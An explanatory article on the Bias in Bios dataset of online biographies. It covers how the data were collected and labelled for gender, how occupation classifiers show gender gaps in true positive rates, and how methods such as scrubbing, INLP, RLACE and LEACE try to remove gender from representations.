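# Bias in Bios: a dataset of online biographies for measuring and removing gender bias

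## How the biographies were collected and labelled

Bias in Bios is a dataset of 397,340 short online biographies in English, each labelled with the person's occupation and gender. A team from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Massachusetts Lowell, Microsoft Research and LinkedIn built it to study gender bias in occupation classification, the task of predicting someone's occupation from a text. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) presents automated recruiting as the motivation. Recruiters often browse candidates' websites by hand to find out their current jobs, and machine learning could automate that work. If the software recognises male surgeons more reliably than female ones, fewer female surgeons will reach the recruiter's list. Researchers have since also used the biographies to test methods that remove information about gender from inside a language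 model.

A classifier works on numbers, so each biography must first be turned into a *representation*, a vector of numbers that encodes the text. De-Arteaga's team tried three kinds, of which the simplest is the bag of words. Its vector has a place for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 if the biography contains that word and a 0 if it does not. A *linear classifier* multiplies each component of the vector by a weight and adds up the products. It has a separate set of weights for each of the 28 occupations and predicts the occupation with the highest total. A word like "patients" might raise the total for nurse and lower the one for architect. When researchers train a linear classifier only to find out whether a representation contains some piece of information, such as gender, they call it a *probe*.

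*Bias in Bios* compares a classifier's performance for women and men using the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier assigns to that occupation. For gender g and occupation y, it is P(Ŷ = y | G = g, Y = y), where Y is the true occupation, Ŷ the predicted one and G the gender. If the test data contain 200 women surgeons and the classifier labels 110 of them as surgeons, their TPR is 55%. Subtracting the men's rate from the women's gives the TPR gender gap for surgeons. The calculation uses both the occupation and gender labels, so a mistake in either distorts the result.

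### From web page to labelled biography

Bias in Bios searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with two capitalised words, as a person's name does, followed by "is a" or "is an", possibly some further words, and then an occupational title. The titles came from the Standard Occupation Classification of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The paper kept the 28 that appeared most often in a trial on a small part of the archive. It also merged a few titles, so that "economics professor" and every other professor with a modifier went into a single professor class. The full search for the 28 titles covered sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018.

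The same biography often appears on several websites and in more than one crawl. De-Arteaga and colleagues treated two biographies as duplicates if the first name, last name and occupation all matched, and if either no middle name was present or one middle name was the beginning of the other (so "J." matches "James"). Under this rule, two different professors with the same common name are treated as one person, and someone who is listed as a poet on one page and a professor on another can stay in the dataset twice.

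Bias in Bios splits the biographies into 258,370 for training (65%), 39,635 for validation, or tuning a classifier before the final test (10%), and 99,335 for testing (25%). It splits each occupation separately because some combinations of gender and occupation are so rare that the test set could otherwise include hardly any of them.

*Bias in Bios* illustrates the labelling with an invented biography that opens "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse." That sentence supplies the label and is then removed. The classifier receives only the rest, which says that she graduated with honours from Lehigh University in 1998 and that Nancy has years of experience in areas such as weight loss surgery and patient support. A second version also leaves out the *explicit gender indicators*, meaning the first name, the pronouns from "he" and "she" to "himself" and "herself", and the titles "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms".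 This step, called *scrubbing*, deletes "she" and "Nancy" from the example and keeps the rest of the text.

Removing a biography's first sentence does not always hide the profession, since a later sentence may well repeat that the person is an attorney or a nurse. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) used every paralegal biography in the validation and test splits that did not name the profession and that its editing software could rewrite for either gender. This left 291 biographies, fewer than half of the roughly 620 paralegal biographies that those splits should contain.

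### What the data look like

The biographies are short, with a median length of 72 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) and a range of 18 to 194. The number of biographies per occupation varies widely, with 118,400 for professors, about 30% of the dataset, and 1,406 for rappers.

Men are the subjects of a little over half the biographies. *Balancing the Scales* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024) reports that women are the subjects of 46.3% of the biographies in a slightly smaller copy of the dataset. They make up 90.9% of the nurses, 50.8% of the physicians, 45.1% of the professors, 15.8% of the software engineers, 14.9% of the surgeons and 9.7% of the rappers. Based on these figures, the test split should contain about 34 women rappers, so changing one prediction moves the true positive rate for that group by about three percentage points. This noise also affects any average that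 gives each occupation equal weight.

Occupation and gender are therefore correlated in the data before any classifier is trained. In *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, a doctoral thesis on fairness in language processing, Jourdan (2024) found that someone who knew only a person's occupation could predict the gender label correctly 62% of the time, compared with about 54% for always answering "male".

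### The gender labels

De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each person's gender from the pronouns in their biography, without asking them. People usually write their own professional biographies in the third person or have someone who knows them do it, so the subject probably chose or approved the pronouns. For this reason the researchers call the labels "(likely) self-identified", though they acknowledge that they cannot be sure the subjects wrote the texts.

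The concession deserves more prominence than it has in the paper. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets and models, displays roughly eighty sample rows from a later copy of *bias in bios*. About a dozen read like entries in commercial directories, with star ratings, accepted insurance plans or a doctor's registry number. The doctors are unlikely to have written these, and the pronoun may well have come from a template. One row, labelled as a male psychologist's biography, is a textbook summary of a theory of human needs. Another compares a teacher's ratings with the state average. It contains no pronoun and is labelled female, although the first name is usually a man's.

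Eighty rows are too few to estimate an error rate, and the original paper reports no check of the gender labels. *MultiContrievers* (2024), a study of text-retrieval models, compared 20 random biographies with their labels by hand. A sample of that size would reveal very frequent errors, but even if all 20 labels were correct, the true error rate could still be above 10%.

The second objection is to the binary gender categories. Bias in Bios raises it in its introduction, saying that a binary model of gender "erases people who do not fit within its assumptions". The only reason given for using such a model is in the notes that accompany Microsoft's release of the code, which describe gender as "binary for simplicity, determined from the pronouns".

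*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of more than two hundred datasets including *Bias in Bios*, describes the general problems with labels like these, which outsiders assign by hand or by rule. Such labels rely on traits that tend to go with membership of a group, so they risk building stereotypes into the data. A fixed list of categories can also harm people it leaves out. The survey recommends self-reported labels, ideally in people's own words, though it found no dataset that had collected them that way. It also recommends that anyone who assigns labels measure their accuracy for each group, and acknowledges that outside labelling is sometimes the only way to test for a bias.

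Assigned gender labels are less of a problem in Bias in Bios than in most datasets that use them, because a pronoun in a text the subject approved is much closer to self-report than a stranger's guess from a photograph. Even where the subject did not choose the pronoun, the label correctly records how the text presents the person, which is what a classifier could react to. The more serious problem is that the dataset has no correct label for someone who goes by "they", so no gap measured on these data can show how a classifier treats non-binary people.

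Newer work has only partly moved beyond treating gender as binary. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) still does so because the official employment statistics it uses for comparison do, and it acknowledges this limitation. *ProText* (2026) has separate categories for gender-neutral pronouns and for no pronouns, but it consists of 640 texts commissioned from 100 people. *SynthBio* (2021), a collection of biographies of invented people, contains many gender-neutral references. It reports that pronouns were often inconsistent within a biography, especially for non-binary subjects, even after human raters had reviewed the texts with instructions to fix this problem.

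### Who is in the sample, and whether they agreed

The 28 occupations are those whose members tend to have biographies on the web. They include attorneys, dentists, poets and yoga teachers, but not drivers, cashiers or cooks. The authors acknowledge that the people in the dataset differ from the workforce as a whole, but think this is unlikely to undermine their findings. That seems fair when comparing women and men within one occupation. It is less convincing for predicting how a recruiting tool would behave on real applicants, most of whom are not professors and many of whom do not write in English.

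Each biography is labelled with a single occupation, based on the wording of its first sentence. One of the sample rows describes a urologist's medical degree, residency and clinical work, but its label is professor. A classifier that answered "physician" would be marked wrong, and some of the errors counted between professors, physicians and surgeons must be of this kind. The dataset has no labels for race, so researchers who later wanted them had to infer them. The authors expected racial bias in the same task and thought their method could measure it if such labels existed.

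The people in the dataset wrote their biographies for visitors to a website, and nobody asked whether they wanted to take part in research. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* argues, in discussing a Slovak social network, that a person who makes a profile public has not clearly agreed to appear in a research dataset for years to come. The same argument applies to Bias in Bios, although the survey does not discuss this dataset in relation to consent. It does discuss the dataset in relation to privacy, as an example of a team publishing code for rebuilding its data but withholding the data themselves. According to the survey, this lowers the risk somewhat but "will not deter motivated actors".

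The later copy on Hugging Face lacks this protection. It contains the biographies themselves, and its sample rows include e-mail addresses and telephone numbers next to people's names.

### Why copies of the dataset differ

On July 5, 2019, De-Arteaga and colleagues released the code for collecting the biographies. Anyone who wanted the dataset had to run the code over all sixteen crawls, which Microsoft estimates takes about four days on a machine with 64 processor cores. Runs did not always give the same results. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used 393,423 biographies and reported that 5,557 others were no longer available on the web. LabHC's copy of the dataset on Hugging Face has different figures again.

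| Copy | Training | Validation | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 258,370 | 39,635 | 99,335 | 397,340 |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | 255,710 | 39,369 | 98,344 | 393,423 |
| LabHC | 257,478 | 39,642 | 99,069 | 396,189 |

The explanations that come with these copies do not fully match the figures. Ravfogel and colleagues give the original size as 399,000, which fits their count of missing biographies but not the 397,340 in the original paper. LabHC describes its copy as the 2020 version, but it has 2,766 more biographies than that version. Its validation split is also seven biographies larger than the original one, which could not happen if pages had only dropped out of the original splits. The 2025 paper *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* attributes a split of 257,000, 40,000 and 99,000 to the 2020 study and gives FairLib, a software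 library for fairness research, as a source. Those are LabHC's numbers, rounded, so a different build seems to have circulated under the 2020 study's name.

Both later versions remain in use. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses LabHC's 257,478 examples for training, and the paralegal and attorney counts in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* match LabHC's proportions. LabHC's copy is the easiest to get, since one line of code loads it. *MUtE* (2026), a September paper on removing concepts from representations, uses the 2020 splits but misprints their total as 399,423. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) uses two different published splits. The copies differ in size by about 1% at most,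 too little to matter for overall accuracy. Mixing them is riskier, because a biography in one copy's test split may be in another's training split.

Researchers also alter or annotate the texts. Jourdan removed e-mail addresses and web links, tidied the punctuation and shortened texts longer than 512 tokens, cutting at the end of a sentence. *medical-bios* contains 10,000 biographies from five medical occupations, and in 100 of them people marked the words that justify the label. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) keeps the first sentence of each biography, so the model only has to find an occupation that the text states outright. Its accuracy therefore cannot be compared with results on the original task.

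## What occupation classifiers learned from the biographies

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained three kinds of occupation classifier on the biographies, each once on the full text and once on scrubbed text. The first represents a biography as a bag of words. The second averages the embeddings of all the words in a biography. These embeddings are lists of numbers that a program called fastText had learned from a large collection of web text, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers. Both classifiers ignore word order and use logistic regression, a linear method that turns weighted totals into probabilities.

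The third is a recurrent neural network, which processes the embeddings in sequence, both forwards and backwards. For each word t, it produces a vector h_t that also depends on the surrounding words. An attention mechanism gives each word a score u_t and converts the scores into weights, α_t = exp(u_t) / Σ exp(u_s), which are positive and add up to 1. The representation of the biography is the weighted sum Σ α_t h_t, so a word with a weight near zero contributes little to it directly.

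The true positive rate (TPR) gender gap for an occupation y, written Gap_y, is the women's TPR minus the men's, so it is negative when the classifier misses a larger share of the women. On full text, the bag-of-words classifier correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons in the test split and 54.5% of the female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 percentage points.

### Gaps that follow the existing imbalance

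Whichever gender is the minority in an occupation tends to have the lower true positive rate, as women do among surgeons. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the gap (women's rate minus men's) and the share of women is above 0.8 for all three classifiers on full text. It stays above 0.7 after names and pronouns are scrubbed.

| Classifier | Correlation, full text | Correlation, scrubbed text | Predictions that change when gender indicators are swapped |
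|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.85 | 0.74 | 5.5% |
| Averaged embeddings | 0.86 | 0.71 | 12.2% |
| Recurrent network | 0.82 | 0.74 | 4.6% |

De-Arteaga and colleagues prove that such a pattern makes an imbalance worse. Let π be the share of women in an occupation where they are the minority, and let T_w and T_m be the true positive rates for women and men. Among the people whom the classifier correctly assigns to the occupation, the ratio of women to men is

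πT_w / ((1 − π)T_m).

If the classifier recognises a smaller share of the women in an occupation than of the men (T_w < T_m), the ratio of women to men among the people it recognises is smaller than π / (1 − π), the ratio in the occupation itself. Women make up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test split. The classifier recognises 54.5% of these women and 71% of the men, so the women it recognises are 0.146 × 0.545 = 8.0% of all surgeons in the split, and the men are 0.854 × 0.71 = 60.6%. Women are therefore 8.0 / 68.6 = 11.6% of the surgeons it recognises.

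The theorem is arithmetic and would hold for any selection with unequal rates. The empirical finding is that the rates are unequal in the direction that hurts the minority. The result covers only people whom the classifier labels correctly, but a recruiter's list of surgeons would also include some physicians and dentists labelled by mistake.

A simulation then repeats the selection ten times. It uses a fitted straight line to predict the recurrent network's gap from a gender's share of the occupation. It assumes that the candidates in each round are exactly the true positives of the round before. The minority shrinks every time. The published update formula adds the gap, although the paper's definition requires subtracting it. The plus sign would make the minority grow, so it looks like a misprint. Even if the true positive rates for female and male surgeons never changed, ten rounds would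 reduce women's share of surgeons from 14.6% to about 1.2%.

That assumption is very strong because it allows no new graduates to enter and no rejected candidates to reapply. The simulation therefore illustrates how the theorem's effect compounds and is not a forecast for any profession. Bias in Bios is more careful about the moral claim, saying that a classifier compounds an injustice only where the original imbalance came from one, such as past discrimination.

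### What remains after scrubbing

Scrubbing narrowed the gender gaps and left overall accuracy about the same. De-Arteaga and colleagues compare it to the curtain that orchestras use in blind auditions. The jury can still hear the candidates' shoes, so orchestras also put down a carpet. Scrubbed biographies can likewise still contain clues to gender.

To measure how much explicit gender indicators alone matter, the researchers took the classifiers trained on full text, removed first names from the test biographies and swapped "she" with "he", "Mr" with "Ms" and so on, leaving everything else unchanged. Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. Some of the changes matched gender stereotypes. The bag-of-words classifier labeled 14.7% of female rappers as models and 7.1% of male paralegals as attorneys, but labeled them correctly once the gender indicators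 were swapped.

These percentages make sense as shares of all the women or men in an occupation. For example, the test split has about 34 female rappers, and five of them make up 14.7%. The paper instead defines the percentages as shares of the biographies that the swap corrects, which cannot be right. For each occupation, those shares would add up to 100% across 27 possible wrong answers, so the largest would be at least 3.7%, but the largest value listed for male yoga teachers is 3.3%.

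The researchers also tested whether scrubbed text still reveals gender. Because occupation alone partly predicts gender, they drew 1,000 biographies of women and 1,000 of men from each of the 21 occupations that had at least that many of each in the training split. Random guessing would be right half the time. A bag-of-words classifier trained to predict gender was right 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent network 68.2%. These figures are lower bounds, because a better classifier might predict gender more accurately.

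Some of the gender information left in the scrubbed biographies is in ordinary words. The gender-predicting network gave the most total attention to "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". In every occupation, the occupation network trained on scrubbed text gave "women" more weight than the one trained on full text did, and the pattern was similar for the other four words. "Bias in Bios" concludes that these words act as proxies for the deleted pronouns.

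Part of this increase could arise because attention weights add up to 1, so deleting "she" and "her" leaves more weight for the remaining words. But "wife" and "husband" gained less than "women", which suggests that redistribution doesn't explain the whole increase. A large weight also doesn't show which occupation a word makes the network more likely to predict, and "women" can be informative about a job for good reasons, as in the biography of a doctor who specialises in women's health. The network gave "women" some weight even in occupations with little or no gap. A plot of the whole vocabulary shows that too many words correlate with gender to delete them all.

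### From job titles to hiring

The classifiers had to predict a job title that a recruiter could usually read in the first sentence of the same web page. The results therefore apply most directly to software that infers people's jobs from pages that do not state them. If such software fails to identify someone as a surgeon, that person could be left out of a search for surgeons.

Identifying a surgeon from a biography is a different task from choosing among surgeons, and a gender gap in the first does not establish the direction of bias in the second. *FAIRE* (2025), a study of résumé screening, had language models rank résumés that differed in the gender suggested by the name. GPT-4o gave women the better average rank (1.15 against 1.50 for men), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored men (1.11 against 1.89 for women), so no single gender gap measured on biographies could predict both results.

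The cause of the gaps is also uncertain. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that women and men may describe themselves differently or have different specialisations within an occupation. If female surgeons were more likely than male surgeons to work in fields whose vocabulary overlaps with that of general physicians, a classifier with no information about gender would miss more of them, and adjusting pronouns would not help. The harm would be the same, because the women would still be missing from the recruiter's list, but it would be wrong to say the classifier penalised them for being women. The pronoun swaps avoid this problem by holding the rest of the biography fixed. They show that gender indicators affect predictions, but not how much of the gap on scrubbed text comes from stereotypes and how much from real differences in work.

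### Penalising the link between names and predictions

In the follow-up *What's in a Name?* (2019), Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues, largely the same team, tried to reduce the gaps during training without using gender labels. They started from the idea that the probability a classifier gives to someone's true occupation should not depend on the person's name. If a software engineer's biography mentions softball, that should not make "software engineer" less likely.

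The method represents each name by the average of the embeddings of the first and last name. These embeddings carry information about gender and ethnicity. When the researchers sorted the names into 12 clusters by similarity, some clusters were mostly female and one was mostly Asian. Training then minimises the usual prediction error plus λ times a penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength. There are two versions:

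- The cluster penalty takes everyone in one occupation and computes, for each cluster of names, the average probability that the classifier gives to the true occupation. It squares the difference between every pair of clusters, averages the squares, and then averages over occupations.
- The covariance penalty needs no clusters. With p_i the probability given to person i's true occupation and n_i the vector for the name, it computes the average of (p_i − p̄)(n_i − n̄) within each occupation, where the bars denote means. The result is a vector that would be zero if the two were uncorrelated. The penalty is its length, averaged over occupations.

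The names appear only in the penalty, so the finished classifier does not need them. To compare classifiers, Romanov and colleagues combine the 28 gaps into one score, the RMS gap:

RMS gap = √( (1/28) Σ Gap_y² ).

The classifier was a single-layer network on a bag of words, and the results below are averages of four training runs. "Balanced TPR" is the true positive rate averaged over occupations. The gap score squares the gaps, so large gaps influence it more. A score of 0.1 corresponds to ten percentage points.

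| Text and penalty | Balanced TPR | RMS gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text, none | 0.788 | 0.173 | 0.511 |
| Full text, cluster (λ = 2) | 0.781 | 0.165 | 0.486 |
| Full text, covariance (λ = 1) | 0.785 | 0.168 | 0.507 |
| Scrubbed text, none | 0.785 | 0.111 | 0.385 |
| Scrubbed text, cluster (λ = 1) | 0.782 | 0.107 | 0.383 |

The penalties barely help. The best of them lowers the RMS gap on full text from 0.173 to 0.165, whereas scrubbing alone lowers it to 0.111 with a smaller loss of accuracy. The paper's abstract accurately states that both versions reduce race and gender biases with almost no loss in performance, but it gives little idea of how small the reductions on the biographies are.

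The method did much better on Adult, a dataset of census records where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The covariance penalty with λ = 2 cut the RMS gap from 0.299 to 0.163, while the balanced TPR fell only from 0.795 to 0.790. With λ = 6 the gap was 0.046, but the balanced TPR fell by 7.3%.

Romanov and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Adult has fewer attributes and only two classes, and it lists race and sex explicitly, so training can shrink the weights on those entries. The biographies have a vocabulary of more than 11,000 words, which lets the classifier satisfy the penalty on the training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. With λ = 2, the RMS gap was 0.05 on the training data, far below its value on the test data. This fits the explanation, although they do not report the training gap without a penalty.

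A difference in the names probably also contributed. The Adult records contain no names, so the researchers assigned each person one from a list that matched their recorded race and sex. These names therefore track the two attributes used in the evaluation much more closely than real names do.

The same paper reports race gaps for the biographies, which deserve less trust than the gender gaps. The researchers had no race labels, so they looked up the share of people with each first name and each last name who are white, averaged the two, and used the result as the probability of labeling a person "white" rather than "non-white". The RMS race gap was 0.051 without a penalty and 0.047 with the cluster penalty at λ = 2. Random errors in the labels mix the two groups and make a real gap look smaller. Because the labels come from names, the score strictly measures a difference between people with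 different kinds of names. The researchers used the labels only for evaluation, and they warn that inferring race this way is inaccurate and reductive.

### Sampling error in the RMS gap

The RMS gap tends to be too large when some groups are small. Suppose the true gap in an occupation is g. The gap measured on a test set is g plus a chance error, which is zero on average and has some variance v. The expected square of the measured gap is then g² + v. Errors in opposite directions would cancel in an ordinary average, but squaring makes them all positive. For n_w women and n_m men,

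v = T_w(1 − T_w)/n_w + T_m(1 − T_m)/n_m.

The test split has about 34 female rappers and 317 male ones. If a classifier's true recognition rate were 70% for both, the true gap would be zero, but the sampling variance v would be about 0.0068, so a typical measured gap would be around eight percentage points.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the same problem affects many common summaries of how a model's performance varies between groups. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people, each group with a true accuracy of 80%. The usual 95% uncertainty intervals, computed by resampling the data, excluded the true variance of zero in all 1,000 runs. To correct for this, they subtract the average estimated sampling variance, and subtract more when resampling because it adds noise. On the Adult data, differences in true positive rates between racial and age groups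 looked certain before this correction, but the intervals included zero afterwards.

The amount of noise in the RMS gap depends on the test set. If a classifier's true recognition rate were 78% for every group, its RMS gap on the full test split would still be about 0.035. Removing that much noise from the 0.111 for scrubbed text leaves about 0.105, so the main results of 2019 hold up. A change from 0.111 to 0.107 is weaker evidence of a real difference. Averaging over four training runs does not reduce this noise, because every run is tested on the same few female rappers.

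### Gaps in newer language models

Researchers still measure these gaps in language models that receive the biography in a prompt, with no special training for the task. The published figures for 2025 and 2026 cover open models, most of them small, and are hard to compare.

Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, gave 30,000 biographies and the list of 28 occupations to 16 models with up to nine billion parameters. Accuracy ranged from 13.9% for SmolLM2-360M to 74.6% for Gemma2-9B. They also measured the gap between the mix of occupations that a model predicts for women and the mix it predicts for men, which was between 20.7 and 27.7 points for 13 of the 16 models. The share of women differs between occupations in the dataset, so even a model that made no mistakes would score about 23 points, and scores in this range are not necessarily bad.

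Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, report RMS gaps of 0.285 for Llama-3.1 and 0.256 for Llama-3.2, both well above the 0.173 of the 2019 bag-of-words classifier. But they used a reduced version of the dataset, LabHC's *Bias_in_Bios_stratify*, whose test split has only about 2,000 biographies. If they tested on that split and it keeps the original proportions, it contains about seven rappers, perhaps one of them a woman, and a model with no true gaps could easily score 0.25 by chance. However, Llama-3.1 scored 0.065 after the paper's debiasing method was applied, which is surprisingly low for so few people, so the test data may have been larger or differently composed. Either way, these numbers are weak evidence that newer models have larger gaps.

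*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) gives a cleaner measurement, though on an easier task. The model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, only had to choose between the right occupation and one fixed alternative, such as nurse or physician. It was right 83% of the time, with an RMS gender gap of 0.103. The gap depends heavily on the alternative. For pastors, where the alternative was teacher, the model was right 30 percentage points more often for men than for women. For surgeons, where the alternative was dentist, the difference was only 3.6 points.

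Proskurina and colleagues then trained the model further on real biographies, with equal numbers from each occupation, and the RMS gap rose to 0.132. It reached 0.194 after five more rounds, in which the model completed the openings of real biographies and trained on the results. Attorneys account for much of the change. The model recognised female and male attorneys at almost the same rate at the start, but by the end it recognised the men 49 points more often, with paralegal as the alternative. When the model instead wrote whole biographies from three examples, the RMS gap peaked at 0.188 and fell back to 0.135 by the fifth round. The gaps for individual occupations also fluctuated. For fashion and other models, the gap in the first experiment went from 7 points in men's favour to 19 in women's after one round, and finished at 24 in men's favour.

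None of these three studies separates the effect of gender from that of different specialisations. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) isolates the effect of first names. It inserted many different first names into the same biographies, 135 of women and 135 of men from each occupation, so differences in people's work could not explain the results. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified pastors more often when they had masculine names and dietitians more often when they had feminine ones.

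## Testing methods that erase gender from representations

Unlike scrubbing, which removes gender indicators from the text, another approach removes gender from the numbers that represent the text. In an early attempt, *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, Prost, Thain and Bolukbasi (2019) trained a recurrent network on the biographies using GloVe word embeddings, which they first debiased with a standard method from 2016. That method finds a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and removes every neutral word's component along it, so that "nurse" no longer leans female. Gendered words like "she" keep theirs. The bias got worse, with the average absolute difference between women's and men's true positive rates rising from 0.091 to 0.119.

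This happens because neutral words, which make up about 95% of a biography, all have small, erratic gender components in the original embeddings. In the average over a biography, these components obscure the pronouns' gender signal. Debiasing removes that noise but keeps the signal, and a probe could then correctly predict gender from the network's representation 88% of the time, up from 86%. Prost and colleagues also tried a stronger debiasing, which removed the gender direction from every word and gave "he" and "she" the same vector. It reduced the probe's accuracy to 66% and the average gap to 0.069. Scrubbing reduced the gap about as much, to 0.070, but it lowered occupation accuracy by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for the stronger debiasing.

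### How the erasure test works

Later methods work on the representation of the whole biography. *Concept erasure* means changing representations so that a chosen concept, here gender, can no longer be read from them, and Bias in Bios became a common test for it. Researchers usually encode each biography with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and take the vector of 768 numbers it computes for a marker at the start of the text. After applying the erasure method to these vectors, they train a probe to predict gender and a classifier to predict occupation, then compute the RMS gap. If the erasure works, the probe is no more accurate than always predicting "male", which is correct about 53.5% of the time.

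The dataset suits this test because every biography is labeled with both gender and occupation, and the two are correlated. If they were unrelated, a method could in principle erase gender without losing any information about occupation. In these data, a careless method will also erase much of what distinguishes a nurse from a surgeon, which lowers occupation accuracy. The biographies also keep their names and pronouns, so there is a lot of gender information to erase. A linear probe on unaltered BERT vectors predicts gender correctly 99.3% of the time.

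### Three linear methods

The linear methods aim for *linear guardedness*, the state in which no linear classifier predicts the concept better than one that ignores the representation.

Ravfogel and colleagues introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020. It trains a linear classifier to predict gender, which gives a vector of weights w, and then removes each representation's component along w:

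x′ = x − (w·x / w·w) w.

That classifier can no longer detect gender, since w·x′ is zero for every biography. But other directions usually still carry information about gender, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, removes its direction, and repeats. It then retrains the occupation classifier on the final vectors. With 300 gender classifiers for BERT, the RMS gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 and occupation accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.88 to 0.47.

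Removing up to 300 of 768 dimensions is a lot of damage for one binary attribute. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, looked for the smallest set of directions that would do. Their method, RLACE, is a game between a gender classifier with weights θ and an opponent that picks a projection P, which deletes k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(gender of person n, θ·Px_n).

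The classifier is trained to minimize its total loss and the opponent to maximize it. Because the set of projections is hard to search, RLACE lets the opponent use weighted averages of projections, and it updates the classifier and opponent in turn. Deleting one direction was enough to lower the probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, while occupation accuracy fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. The RMS gap fell from 0.145 to 0.109. In the same experiment, the probe still predicted gender with 99.0% accuracy after INLP removed its first direction, and removing a hundred directions lowered occupation accuracy by seven points.

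In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found a good direction even more simply, by taking the difference between the two classes' average vectors. On word embeddings, a single projection along it did what took INLP 14 rounds. Adding random projections then reproduced INLP's apparent improvement on a word-similarity test, so that improvement probably came from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender.

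In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that representations are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean vector. Equal means are sufficient because a linear classifier's average score for each group is the score it gives to that group's mean vector. If women and men have the same mean vector, they therefore get the same average score. The losses used to train linear classifiers are convex, so replacing the individual scores within a group with their average never increases the group's average loss. The classifier can therefore do no better than giving everyone the same score.

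LEACE makes the means equal with a formula that needs no repeated training:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

From right to left, it does the following:

- It subtracts μ, the mean of all the representations.
- W "whitens" the result, meaning that it rescales the data until they vary equally in every direction and their components are uncorrelated.
- P keeps only the part that is correlated with gender. With two genders this is a single direction, the line between the whitened means of women and men.
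- W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original x.

Whitening lets the method account for correlations between components. Of all the linear maps (with an added constant) that achieve linear guardedness, the method's map changes the vectors least, measured by average squared distance.

On BERT, LEACE lowered the RMS gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and occupation accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%. When Belrose and colleagues refitted the occupation classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered to 78.1% but the gap rose to 0.158. The lower gap therefore seems to depend on using a classifier fitted before the erasure. A refitted classifier can put new weight on the remaining features that correlate with occupation, including some that differ between women and men in the same job. INLP and RLACE both retrain the occupation classifier after erasure, so 0.158 is the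 fairer figure to compare with their gaps.

| Method, on frozen BERT | Gender directions removed | Occupation accuracy | RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 2020 paper | up to 300 | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 |
| INLP, in the RLACE paper | 100 | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
| RLACE | 1 | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| LEACE, before refitting | 1 | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 |
| LEACE, after refitting | 1 | 79.3% → 78.1% | 0.198 → 0.158 |

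Rows from different papers are hard to compare. Before any erasure, the gap ranges from 0.145 to 0.198, although every row uses the same language model and nearly the same biographies. The RLACE experiment first compressed the vectors to 300 dimensions, which may explain some of the variation. Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe their rerun of the INLP experiments as nearly identical to the original, yet they list a gap of 0.065 for INLP on BERT, where the 2020 paper has 0.095. Their own method left a gap of 0.083 and had 75.2% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for INLP. They also report a gap of 0.001 for their method on bags of words, which can hardly be right, since sampling error alone would produce a much larger gap.

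### Why erasure does not equalise true positive rates

In the RLACE experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues also used a BERT model they had fine-tuned to predict occupation. Erasing one direction lowered the probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the RMS gap fell only from 0.123 to 0.117, less than it varied between training runs. They conclude that the connection between the probe's accuracy and the size of the gap is "not clear cut".

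A classifier can have no gap in true positive rate (TPR) between women and men and still reveal gender. Suppose that of 100 women, 90 are nurses and 10 are surgeons, and that of 100 men, 10 are nurses and 90 are surgeons. A perfect classifier recognises every nurse and every surgeon, so it has no TPR gap. But it predicts "nurse" for 90% of the women and 10% of the men, so anyone who sees its predictions can guess gender correctly nine times out of ten. A classifier could not make these predictions from a representation that contained no information about gender.

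Now suppose that erasure succeeds completely, so that the classifier predicts "nurse" equally often for women and men. Let t be the share of nurses it labels as nurses and f the share of surgeons it labels as nurses. If t and f are each the same for both genders, so that there are still no gaps, it predicts "nurse" for 0.9t + 0.1f of the women and 0.1t + 0.9f of the men. These are equal only if t = f, which means the classifier does not distinguish nurses from surgeons at all. If it instead predicts "nurse" for half of each group and makes as few mistakes as possible, it correctly labels all 10 male nurses but only 50 of the 90 female ones, so erasing gender completely has created a gap of 44 points.

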